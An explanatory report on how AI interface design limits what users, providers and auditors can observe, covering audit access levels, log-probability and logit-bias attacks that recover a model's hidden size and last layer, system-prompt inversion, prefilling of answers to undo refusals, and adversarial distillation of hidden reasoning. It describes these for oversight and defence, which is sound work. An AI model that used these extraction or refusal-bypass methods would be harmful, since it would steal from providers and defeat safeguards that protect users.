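# How the design of AI interfaces limits what users and overseers can observe or do

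## What an AI interface is and who sees what through it

Most people who use an advanced AI model reach it through a chat window, an app or a connection between two computer programs, while the model itself stays on machines that a company controls. That company chooses what users may send, what they get back and what gets recorded. Many of these product decisions also affect how easily someone can misuse or copy the model, and how much a researcher or a government can learn about it without relying on the company's account.

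A *model* is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them, and they largely determine what the model produces for a given input. A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one, and the process repeats. The *prompt* is the input that a person or program submits. A *system prompt* contains standing instructions that the company behind an application places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. An *application programming interface* (API) is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another, so a company's software can query a model without anyone typing into a chat window. A *tool* is an outside function that a model can call,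 such as a web search or a command line. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, with little or no human oversight.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines most of these terms in much the same way. It also distinguishes a model from a *system*, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat window or a content filter. Users nearly always deal with a system. Someone who gets a refusal from a chatbot usually cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter stopped the request before the model received it.

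An *interface* here means everything through which a party reaches a model, including what that party can observe and what it can do. Even skilled, paying customers may be able to observe and do little. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to write the weights of a small neural network that steers a tractor. Through the public APIs, they could set how much effort each model put into its reasoning and cap the length of its answers. OpenAI's server kept the conversation between turns, while the researchers' own program resent the whole conversation to Anthropic each time. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) replicated work on the same technique with Claude Opus 5.5. Its author received only a summary of the model's reasoning and could control that reasoning only through an effort setting,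 without being able to switch it off or give it a token budget.

### The parties

Six kinds of party matter, and each has its own two lists for the same model.

| Party | Can usually observe | Can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| User | Answers, sometimes a summary of the model's reasoning | Write prompts, upload files, change a few settings |
| Business customer, which builds a product on the API | Its own system prompt, its users' prompts and the answers, token counts | Choose the model, write the system prompt, attach tools, keep its own logs |
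| Provider, which runs the model | Weights, full reasoning, and prompts and answers for as long as it keeps them | Change the model, filter requests, suspend accounts, withdraw the service |
| Cloud reseller, which sells another company's model on its own machines | Traffic and stored data on its own platform | Host the model, hold the records |
| Outside researcher | What a customer observes, or more by special agreement | Send test prompts, or more by special agreement |
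| Regulator | Documents and test results that companies supply | Demand information or changes, where the law allows it |

A model's provider has less access to records than the table suggests when customers use the model through a reseller. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the cloud company is the data processor on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Google's service that Google manages. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform, because, the company says, some attacks become visible only across many requests. Under the same policy, however, the records of Bedrock customers stay in Amazon's cloud. Microsoft described a similar split in 2024. Its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* stated that Microsoft hosted OpenAI's models itself and that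 the service did not interact with anything OpenAI operated. An investigator who wants the record of a conversation may therefore have to ask a company that had no part in training the model.

### Five types of interface

An *endpoint* is an address in an API that offers one kind of service. The standard one today is the chat endpoint, which takes a conversation in a fixed format of turns and returns the model's next turn. Each of the five types below differs from it.

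A *raw completion* interface does not use the chat format. The customer sends any text, such as a half-written poem or a page of code, and the model continues it. OpenAI has been retiring the models behind its version. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum, lists gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002 for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

A *hosted agent* keeps acting after its first answer. The provider runs the loop in which the model calls a tool, receives the result and chooses the next step, and usually runs the tools too. The customer sets the task and the permitted tools, then sees events as they arrive. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* contrasts this service with "direct model prompting access", where customers build the loop themselves. OpenAI's Agents API, in public beta, includes a browser that OpenAI hosts (OpenAI, 2026).

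A *sandbox* is a computing environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and tools an agent can reach. Hosting an agent means running it, and the provider that does this often runs the sandbox too. But a customer can also run the sandbox on its own machines, and then the provider can't directly see what happens there.

A customer using a *batch endpoint* submits a file of many requests and collects the answers later, so they cannot react to one answer before sending the next request.

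Unlike a batch job, a *fine-tuning endpoint* changes the model. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private variant on them, and the customer queries that variant without receiving its weights. OpenAI is closing its self-serve version. In May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never used the service, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers.

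### Downloadable weights, and the case for keeping them back

Open-weight models are the extreme case because people can use them without any provider's interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines them as models whose weights anyone can download and then use or modify without restriction. Users can read every intermediate value in the network, change any weight and train away the model's refusals, and the developer sees none of this. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, notes that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace. Users may still be unable to see the training data and source code, which a developer can withhold when publishing the weights.

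*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places this option on a scale of six levels, from most closed to most open: fully closed, where the developer shares nothing; staged release; hosted access; cloud or API access; downloadable; and fully open. At the hosted and API levels, the model stays on machines that the user does not control. The scale is useful for comparing release decisions but too coarse for comparing interfaces, because all five types above fall within those two levels, and a provider can greatly change what it reveals or records without leaving them.

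Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) makes the main argument for not letting people download powerful models. The AI community had been debating publication norms, meaning which code, weights and details a developer should disclose. Shevlane thought this debate left out the option of letting people use a model without possessing it, as they can with other software. The developer keeps the model and allows "arm's length interactions" with it. This requires controls that restrict what people use the system for, and controls that stop them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system.

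Both controls work better in the cloud than on a user's own hardware. Someone with a local copy can remove its limits without the developer knowing. With a cloud service, the developer can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who break the rules. It can also narrow or withdraw the service later, whereas it cannot recall a downloaded file. Shevlane's plain-language summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are apparent they are already irreversible.

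Shevlane also argued against secrecy. Developers had kept many of the previous year's most capable models private, so outsiders could not study them. Shevlane's example of a middle course was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that researchers and companies queried through an API. OpenAI prohibited certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, but outside researchers still tested the model's truthfulness and biases. Shevlane wanted researchers to have deeper access. They might submit code for the provider to run on the model and receive only the results, or they might get special logins with more access than commercial users had.

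All this depends heavily on the developer's good faith. OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit. Shevlane responded to the objection that structured access centralises power by suggesting that a neutral third party could make such decisions, or that governments could require companies to let outsiders study widely used models. But these were hopes for the future, and structured access works without them. One company sets the rules and holds the logs, and it can shut out a researcher whose work is unwelcome as easily as a criminal. The case for keeping models in the cloud seems strong on preventing misuse, but it is much weaker on accountability because it assumes that the developer wants outside scrutiny.

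### How deep the access goes

Shevlane did not settle how much of a model's workings a developer can expose before an attacker could steal the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) provided terms for discussing that problem, some of them taken from software testing.

With *black-box access*, an auditor submits inputs they have designed and analyses the outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities used to pick each token or the activations (the values the network computes on the way to its output). *White-box access* is complete. The auditor has the weights, the activations and the gradients (which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the result), and can fine-tune the model.

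With what Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box access*, an auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of auditing techniques, copying is the only thing that full white-box access adds. De facto access is unusually important for oversight because fear of theft is one of the main reasons providers refuse deeper access. Shevlane's idea of sending in code and getting back results is a version of this kind of access.

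*Outside-the-box access* covers information about how a developer built and deployed the system, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. It is separate from the levels of access to the model itself. An auditor could read every training document without being able to send the model one prompt, while a hobbyist with downloaded weights has the model but not this information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also separate access to the model from information about it, and add a third factor, the time an evaluator gets.

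Commercial interfaces fit these categories only roughly. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as requiring white-box or de facto white-box access. But a customer of a fine-tuning endpoint can change the weights, within limits, and may still observe little more than text. What a party can do and what it can observe don't necessarily increase together, so they are kept in separate lists.

### One request through five interfaces

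Suppose someone asks for help speeding up a half-finished script that checks which machines on a network accept connections. Network administrators run such scripts to find forgotten servers, while intruders run them to find a way in, and both might word the request identically.

A person who wants a model's help with a script can use several kinds of interface. With a raw completion interface, the person pastes in the code and the model continues it. A hosted agent rewrites the file and tests it on the provider's machines. In a sandbox setup, the person's own program queries the model through a chat endpoint and runs the code on a local machine without internet access. In a batch job, the script is one entry among thousands. With fine-tuning, the person first trains a variant of the model on a collection of network code, then asks that variant for help.

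The records listed in the table are based on OpenAI's November 2026 retention terms for customers without special arrangements. The last row covers downloadable weights for comparison.

| Interface | What the user receives | What the provider records | What an outsider could later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw completion | More code, with token probabilities where the provider offers them | Prompt and output, normally for up to 30 days | Whether the same text gives similar results, while the provider still serves the model |
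| Hosted agent | A finished file and a history of messages and tool calls | The same logs, plus the stored session until someone deletes it | The session history, if the customer or provider hands it over |
| Sandbox on the user's machine | Suggested code and commands, and the results of running them locally | Prompts, outputs and any results that the user's program sends back, normally for up to 30 days | The machine's own logs, if the user kept them |
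| Batch endpoint | A file of answers, some time later | The same logs, plus stored job data until someone deletes it | The request and answer files, if the customer kept them |
| Fine-tuning endpoint | Answers from a private variant | The same logs, plus stored training data until someone deletes it | The training examples, if the customer shares them, and the variant's answers, if the customer lends access |
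| Downloadable weights | An answer and every internal value behind it | Nothing | The whole computation, if the user saved the prompt and settings |

How much a provider records depends mostly on what the service has to store to work. A provider can answer a single prompt without storing it, and some customers have zero data retention, under which it does roughly that, although Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Agents, batches and fine-tuning jobs can't work that way, because the service has to store something between steps. The ordinary zero-retention arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic don't cover hosted agents or batches. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an agent's session as a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which one can reconstruct the whole run.

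In the network script example, that log shows the provider which addresses the agent tried to contact during a hosted session. The provider can infer far more about the person's purpose from these addresses than from the code. If the same person runs the script in a local sandbox and reports back only that it works, the provider sees just a harmless-looking conversation about programming. The outsider has less access in nearly every row, since most of the evidence belongs to the customer or the provider and one of them has to release it.

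Each interface raises four questions. The first is how much it would help a person with bad intentions misuse the model, and whether the provider would notice. The second is how much of the model someone could extract, either by working out its parameters or by training another model on its outputs. The third is how use is logged, including who holds the record and for how long. The fourth is what an outside researcher can establish independently. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how different forms of access affect misuse and model theft among the field's unanswered questions, and finds current APIs too shallow and inflexible for much outside research.

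An interface can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have token probabilities because they make measurements of a model's abilities less noisy, but warn that an evaluator could also use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

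## Raw completions, token probabilities and the copying of model parameters

Token probabilities are useful both to an evaluator and to someone trying to steal a model's parameters because they come directly from the end of the model's computation, whereas the text of an answer is only one random draw from those probabilities. The arithmetic in the last stage of the computation is short enough to do by hand.

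### From a hidden vector to a word

A language model passes the prompt through many layers of calculation to produce a list of numbers, the hidden vector *h*. The length of this list is the *hidden size*, *d*. A final table of weights, *W*, then converts *h* into one score (a *logit*) for each of the *V* tokens in the model's vocabulary. *W* has a row of *d* numbers for every token. The model computes a token's score by multiplying each number in that token's row by the matching number in *h* and adding the results. The full list of scores is the product *Wh*.

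The *softmax* function turns scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy model with five tokens and a hidden size of two, and let the rows of *W* be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1). If a prompt produces *h* = (1, 2), the scores are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, and softmax gives probabilities of about 8%, 22%, 59%, 3% and 8%. Software then draws one token at random with those odds. A *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of one of these figures, so the third token's is about −0.52.

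Some interfaces let the customer adjust how the next token is drawn. *Temperature* divides every score before softmax, so a low setting makes the most likely token even more likely and a high one makes the probabilities more even. *Top-k* restricts the draw to the *k* most likely tokens, and *top-p* restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. A *logit bias* adds a number to the score of a token the customer chooses. In the toy model, a bias of 2 on the fourth token raises its probability from 3% to 18%.

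### What the chat format takes away

A raw completion endpoint does not reveal *h* or *W*, but it can return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position and accept the settings above. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes two options that customers could once combine on OpenAI's endpoint, one that repeated the prompt in the response and one that returned log-probabilities. Together they gave the model's probability for every token of a text the customer had written, which amounts to a scored query. OpenAI blocked the combination in 2023.

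A chat endpoint puts the customer's text in a user turn, then opens a new turn for the model. A half-finished poem therefore reaches the model as a message to answer rather than text to continue. Under Anthropic's old Text Completions format, the customer typed both speakers' labels into a single string and could write anything after the model's label.

Anthropic's later Messages format gave each turn its own field but, at first, still let customers write the opening of the answer, which is called *prefilling*. In an example from Anthropic, the customer supplies "Hello, my name is" and Claude continues. Developers often prefilled an opening bracket to get an answer in a fixed data format. A chat format rules out free continuation, but it is compatible with prefilling, sampling settings and log-probabilities, so removing those is a separate decision by the provider.

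### Which controls were left in 2026

OpenAI began labelling its Completions API "legacy" in 2023 and had no plans to release new public models on it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the label means that customers can expect a shutdown at some point. OpenAI shut down older completion models such as ada, curie and davinci in January 2024. It scheduled their replacements for shutdown on 28 September 2026, although *Deprecation notice* lists a later date, 23 October, for customers' fine-tuned variants of babbage-002. Microsoft retired babbage-002 and davinci-002 on its Azure cloud in January 2025.

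Anthropic withdrew customers' controls over output model by model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, it told customers to set temperature or top-p but not both. Prefilling, which let customers write the start of a response, ended with the 4.6 generation on every cloud that sells the models, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a guide for users of Agno's agent software. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* documentation says that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k produces an error on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release notes* extend that rule to Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. In August, version 1.0 of the company's Python library dropped Text Completions and all three sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model also rejects requests that force it to call a tool,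 which had been another way to dictate how a response begins.

Google still allowed prefilling as of July 2026. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Gemini model tested accepted it, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Log-probabilities were already scarce in late 2025, when OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025). APIs that do return probabilities typically give them for only the 20 most likely tokens, as *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes.

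| Control | Where customers still had it | Where they had lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing free text | Open-weight models | OpenAI's completion models, Anthropic's Python library |
| Writing the start of the answer | Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (July 2026) | Claude models from the 4.6 generation on |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with limits | Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 |
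| Log-probabilities | A few OpenAI models (late 2025) | Other major commercial providers |

### What a probability saves a researcher

Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A service with millions of users would produce that answer many times a day. If the answer has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, a researcher needs *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 samples.

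And those samples secure only a single sighting. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 sightings, and so a million samples.

Suppose the answer is three tokens long, and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.02, the second 0.05 given the first, and the third 0.1 given both. The probability of the whole answer is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, the same 1 in 10,000. One scored query returns all three token probabilities.

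Without scored queries, a researcher can get the same result in three requests by reading the first token's probability, prefilling the answer with that token, reading the second token's probability, and repeating the step for the third. This method needs both prefilling and log-probabilities, so it fails if the interface removes either. The cap of 20 tokens can also block it. A token with a probability of 5% or more is always in the top 20, because no more than 20 tokens can be that likely at once, but the 2% token may well fall outside.

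Sampling is cheap when answers are three tokens long, but newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, 30,000 samples would cost about $600 and a million about $20,000. An academic group could afford $600 for one question, but hardly for hundreds of questions.

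A scored query gives the probability of only one exact wording, which limits its advantage because a dangerous answer can be worded in thousands of ways. Reasoning is the bigger problem, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it, and a scored query covers only one version of that reasoning. To get the overall rate of dangerous answers, a researcher would have to sample many versions of the reasoning and average the results. Log-probabilities would still make the average less noisy, but they can't replace sampling as they could for older models.

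### How the scores give away the hidden size

An attacker querying the toy model might see the scores but know neither *W* nor *h*. The first prompt gives (1, 2, 3, 0, 1). A second, with hidden vector (3, 1), gives (3, 1, 4, 5, −2). A third gives (2, −1, 1, 5, −3), which is the second list minus the first.

This happens because every hidden vector in the toy model has two numbers, so it is a mixture of the first two hidden vectors, and its scores are the same mixture of the first two lists of scores. However many prompts the attacker sends, the number of independent lists, called the *rank*, stays at two, which equals *d*. Each prompt's five scores give a point on a flat two-dimensional surface inside a five-dimensional space.

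Production models also have vocabularies much larger than their hidden sizes. Carlini and colleagues give GPT-4's vocabulary as about 100,000 tokens, while hidden sizes run to several thousand. The attacker sends slightly more than *d* random prompts, where *d* is the hidden size, stacks the lists of scores, and counts the independent directions using singular value decomposition, which tolerates rounding errors. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the count rose with every query until it reached 2,048 and then stayed there.

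The same calculation yields *W*, up to an unknown *d* × *d* mixing. In the toy model, the attacker learns which flat surface the scores lie on but not which axes the model uses to describe positions on it. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for a model with the usual transformer design, this ambiguity can't be fully removed using the scores alone.

Real APIs return log-probabilities rather than scores, but this is a minor obstacle. Within one prompt, the two differ by the same constant for every token, and subtracting each list's average removes that constant.

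APIs also returned only the top five or so tokens, but attackers could use logit bias to get around this limit. An attacker adds a large bias to four chosen tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the token that normally ranks first. Subtracting the bias from their log-probabilities and comparing the results with that token's log-probability shows how far apart the original scores were. The next request repeats this for four more tokens. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer, because the attacker needs the scores of only slightly more than *d* tokens.

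### What the 2024 attacks recovered

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models that were on sale on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct and asked them not to publish two.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering *W*, up to the mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
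| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage, and deleting the data afterwards. For the other three models, the researchers only estimated what recovery would take, to protect the weights.

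In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published nearly the same attack on a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. From almost 6,000 lists of probabilities, they found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated the true hidden size at 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would raise the count, and from this they guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters. The upper limit of 4,650 was measured, but the 4,096 figure relies on the power-of-two convention, and the parameter count relies on a further convention. The size estimate cost less than $1,000.

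These sums are tiny, but the attack recovers only the last layer, a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which Carlini and colleagues also tested the method, that layer holds about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it, and no immediate practical consequences of learning this one. But they showed for the first time that someone with an ordinary customer account could extract exact, secret parameters from a commercial model.

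Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before multiplying by *W*, so their scores lie on a many-dimensional ellipse within the flat surface. Fitting that ellipse would remove much of the remaining ambiguity about *W*, but doing so could be expensive. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in a 2025 paper that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fitting would also take thousands of years with their software.

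### How providers closed the gap, and what stayed open

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that providers restricted log-probabilities and logit bias, and cites this as proof that an interface's design directly determines how well it protects a model.

Hiding log-probabilities while keeping logit bias slows an attack but doesn't stop it. An attacker can adjust a token's bias until that token just overtakes the most likely one, and the bias at that point reveals the gap between their scores. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack was about ten times cheaper with both features than with logit bias alone. In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues added that the expense falls mostly on the first person to map a model's flat surface, because once that map is published, others need to measure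 only about *d* tokens to work out the rest of any list.

Removing logit bias was the stronger defence, and nobody in 2024 knew how to recover full outputs without it. But customers use the feature to block unwanted words, so Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the order of tokens from most to least likely is enough to approximate the last layer. A list of banned tokens would still let users do this, because they can find the order by repeatedly requesting the top token and then banning it.

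The danger is still mostly theoretical. The test model, Pythia 70M, is tiny by commercial standards, and one of the recoveries used 65,536 complete rankings of a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Collecting those rankings by banning one token at a time would take more than 3 billion requests. An API that shows only a modest number of top-ranked tokens avoids the problem.

Providers can also keep the feature but make the scores less accurate. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores so that their rank no longer matches the model's hidden size. Carlini and colleagues had suggested padding the last layer with random noise to make a model appear wider than it is, and they made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, look as if it had 1,024. This is an attractive compromise if the changes to the scores are small. But an evaluator measuring the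 probability of a 1-in-10,000 answer would want to know how large the changes are, and the provider might not want to disclose that.

Besides parameters, probabilities can leak an application's system prompt, which affects every probability that the model produces. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes reconstructing a hidden prompt this way. That harms the business customer who wrote the prompt more than the provider. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple found that when a model takes both images and text, its top scores can carry details of an image that the task did not call for. Probabilities also help people train imitations of a model, although text alone is enough.

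### Why the start of an answer matters for misuse

A model generates each token based on all the text before it, including the part of the answer already written. Safety training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, but much of what it learns concerns the first few words of the answer. The model is likely to continue the way the answer began, so if the answer opens with agreement instead of a refusal, the model will probably help with the request.

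Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and begins to agree the other 1%, and that once it has begun to agree, it gives the harmful answer 90% of the time. An ordinary user then gets the harmful answer 0.9% of the time. A user who can write the agreeable opening for the model gets it 90% of the time, 100 times as often, because the part of the response where the model would usually refuse is already written.

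Raw completion adds a second weakness, because a model that learned to refuse within a chat may not treat a bare document as a request. The oldest completion models also had little training in refusal. Panfilov and colleagues offer some practical evidence on prefilling. They needed a Claude model that would copy out text that stronger models keep hidden, and chose Haiku 4.5 partly because it still accepted a prefilled answer.

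Providers have other defences. Developers can train a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, and Anthropic runs safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5's output while the model is still writing. These classifiers can catch a harmful answer regardless of who wrote its first words. But they miss some, so it is still risky to give every anonymous customer a control that can undo most of a model's own resistance.

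### Whether the withdrawals went too far

The two 2024 papers reported almost the same discovery but drew nearly opposite lessons from it. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability and listed defences. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers should consider leaving it open, because the flat surface also works as a model's signature. If the probabilities change but the surface stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the surface moves, the last layer has changed too. Customers could use this to detect unannounced updates. Finlayson and colleagues judged that this benefit outweighed the harm, since knowing the hidden size does not help a competitor build a better model.

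Providers sided with the first view. The evidence from these attacks supports removing logit bias much more strongly than it supports hiding log-probabilities. Every attack that Carlini and colleagues devised needed a logit bias. An API that returned the top 20 log-probabilities and accepted no bias would have stopped them all and still given researchers most of what they need to measure rare answers. The top scores would still leak information, as Fedzechkina and colleagues found, and probabilities would still help imitators. Both are real problems, but imitators can manage without probabilities, and a provider could switch them off for customers who handle sensitive images.

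The case against prefilling is stronger. Misusing it is easy and needs no mathematics, and because each misuse works within a single request, limiting the number of requests would not help. Honest developers lose little without it, since providers now offer other ways to control the format of an answer. Safety researchers lose more, because they use prefilling to test whether a model can recover after a bad start.

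The reasons for removing the temperature setting are harder to judge. Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might leak scores through a long series of queries, but they did not demonstrate it. A researcher who can't lower the temperature gets more variation between runs and needs more samples to repeat someone else's result.

As a partial solution, Finlayson and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper on rankings that providers show the order of the top *d* tokens without their probabilities. For Pythia 70M, any depth between roughly 370 and 16,000 tokens was enough to identify the model but too little to recover its last layer well. Rankings of the complete vocabulary are extremely sensitive to changes in the model. A single training step that moved no weight by more than about 0.0001 broke the match, and so did storing the same weights at lower precision,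 which a provider might do merely to save money. With only the top *d* tokens, a customer could catch a switch to a different model but would probably miss an update as small as that training step. Rankings also can't be used to measure how likely a 1-in-10,000 answer is, because that requires the probabilities.

Special access for researchers would avoid most of these trade-offs, since the worst risks come from offering the controls to everyone. A provider can grant log-probabilities and a choice of sampling method to a vetted evaluator under contract, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. Providers publicly advertise narrower access. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 in 2026, it invited researchers to apply for continued access but did not mention probabilities. Continued access helps researchers repeat old experiments. They can still make all these measurements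 on open-weight models, where they have direct access to *W* and *h*, but the results may not hold for the most capable closed models, whose rare answers outsiders mostly have to find by sampling.

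## Hidden reasoning and defences against distillation

The sampling that outsiders use to study a closed model can also help a competitor copy it. The competitor sends the model many prompts, saves the responses and trains its own model on them. This is called *distillation*, and the closed model is the *teacher* and the competitor's model the *student*. Distillation reveals none of the teacher's weights, but it can transfer the teacher's abilities, which are worth far more to a competitor than the exact weights in the last layer.

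Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses the term *adversarial distillation* for unauthorised copying, which is often covert and against the developer's terms. A prime target is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. This text is called *hidden reasoning* when the provider withholds it or shows only a summary.

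### Why reasoning is worth copying

Suppose a teacher model multiplies 17 by 24 and answers 408. Its reasoning might be "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408". A student model trained on only the answer can do little except memorise it, while the reasoning contains a method that also works for 17 × 25.

The usual training method, *supervised fine-tuning*, adjusts the student's weights to reduce

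*L* = −Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability that the student gives to that token. A bare answer contributes only a term or two to this sum. A worked answer contributes dozens, and each is a small step from the text before it. In a long programming task, the reasoning also records which files the teacher checked first, which explanations it rejected and how it tested its fix. Little of that appears in the finished code.

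Providers have other reasons to hide reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues note that it can contain users' data, tool results and secrets from the conversation, and may expose how a model's refusals work. They also found that the reasoning sometimes contained dangerous information even when the model had properly refused a request. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stopped returning raw reasoning through their APIs.

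### How much a summary holds back

Two providers have measured how much less student models gain from training on summaries than on full reasoning. According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic found that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The lower score is still high, but working out how much of the benefit the summaries preserved would also require the student's score before training.

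OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) covers a similar study in cybersecurity. According to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), student models trained on exact reasoning generally did better than those trained on summaries. They kept their lead after some *reinforcement learning*, in which training rewards a model's successful attempts at problems.

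Researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, although a real competitor would keep training the student model. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning after distillation and found that some defences that had looked effective failed. After this extra training, data that anyone can easily get from current APIs improved student models' reasoning as much as the full hidden text did.

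*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a plausible reason for this. Fine-tuning lets a student model solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, so it has more advanced successes to learn from. A rough imitation of the teacher may be enough to start that process.

OpenAI's study and the one by Javaheri and colleagues may both be right, since they covered different tasks and OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already decided to hide the reasoning whose value they were testing. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough to approximately reconstruct the reasoning, and a good summary might well leak that much.

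A copier can even work from answers alone by having a model generate the reasoning afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed response. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct reasoning from answers, and student models learn from these reconstructions too. Hiding the original reasoning makes copying more expensive and probably less accurate, but it can't prevent copying while the provider still sells answers.

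### How a customer carries reasoning it cannot read

The model itself often needs its earlier reasoning. An agent that stops to call a tool has to remember why it did so when the result arrives. The provider could store the text in the meantime, but the large providers generally have the customer carry it instead, in a form that only the provider can read:

1. The customer's program sends a prompt.
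2. The model writes its reasoning, followed by an answer or a tool call.
3. The provider encrypts the reasoning and returns it as a block, together with the answer and often a summary.
4. The customer's program keeps the block and sends it back with the next message.
5. The provider checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and gives the text to the model along with the new message.

The provider protects the reasoning with *authenticated encryption*. It uses a secret key to turn the reasoning into unreadable ciphertext, and computes a short *tag* from the key and the ciphertext. Anyone who changes even one character of the ciphertext cannot compute the matching tag without the key, so the provider can reject the block. The customer therefore cannot read the reasoning or rewrite it to steer the model.

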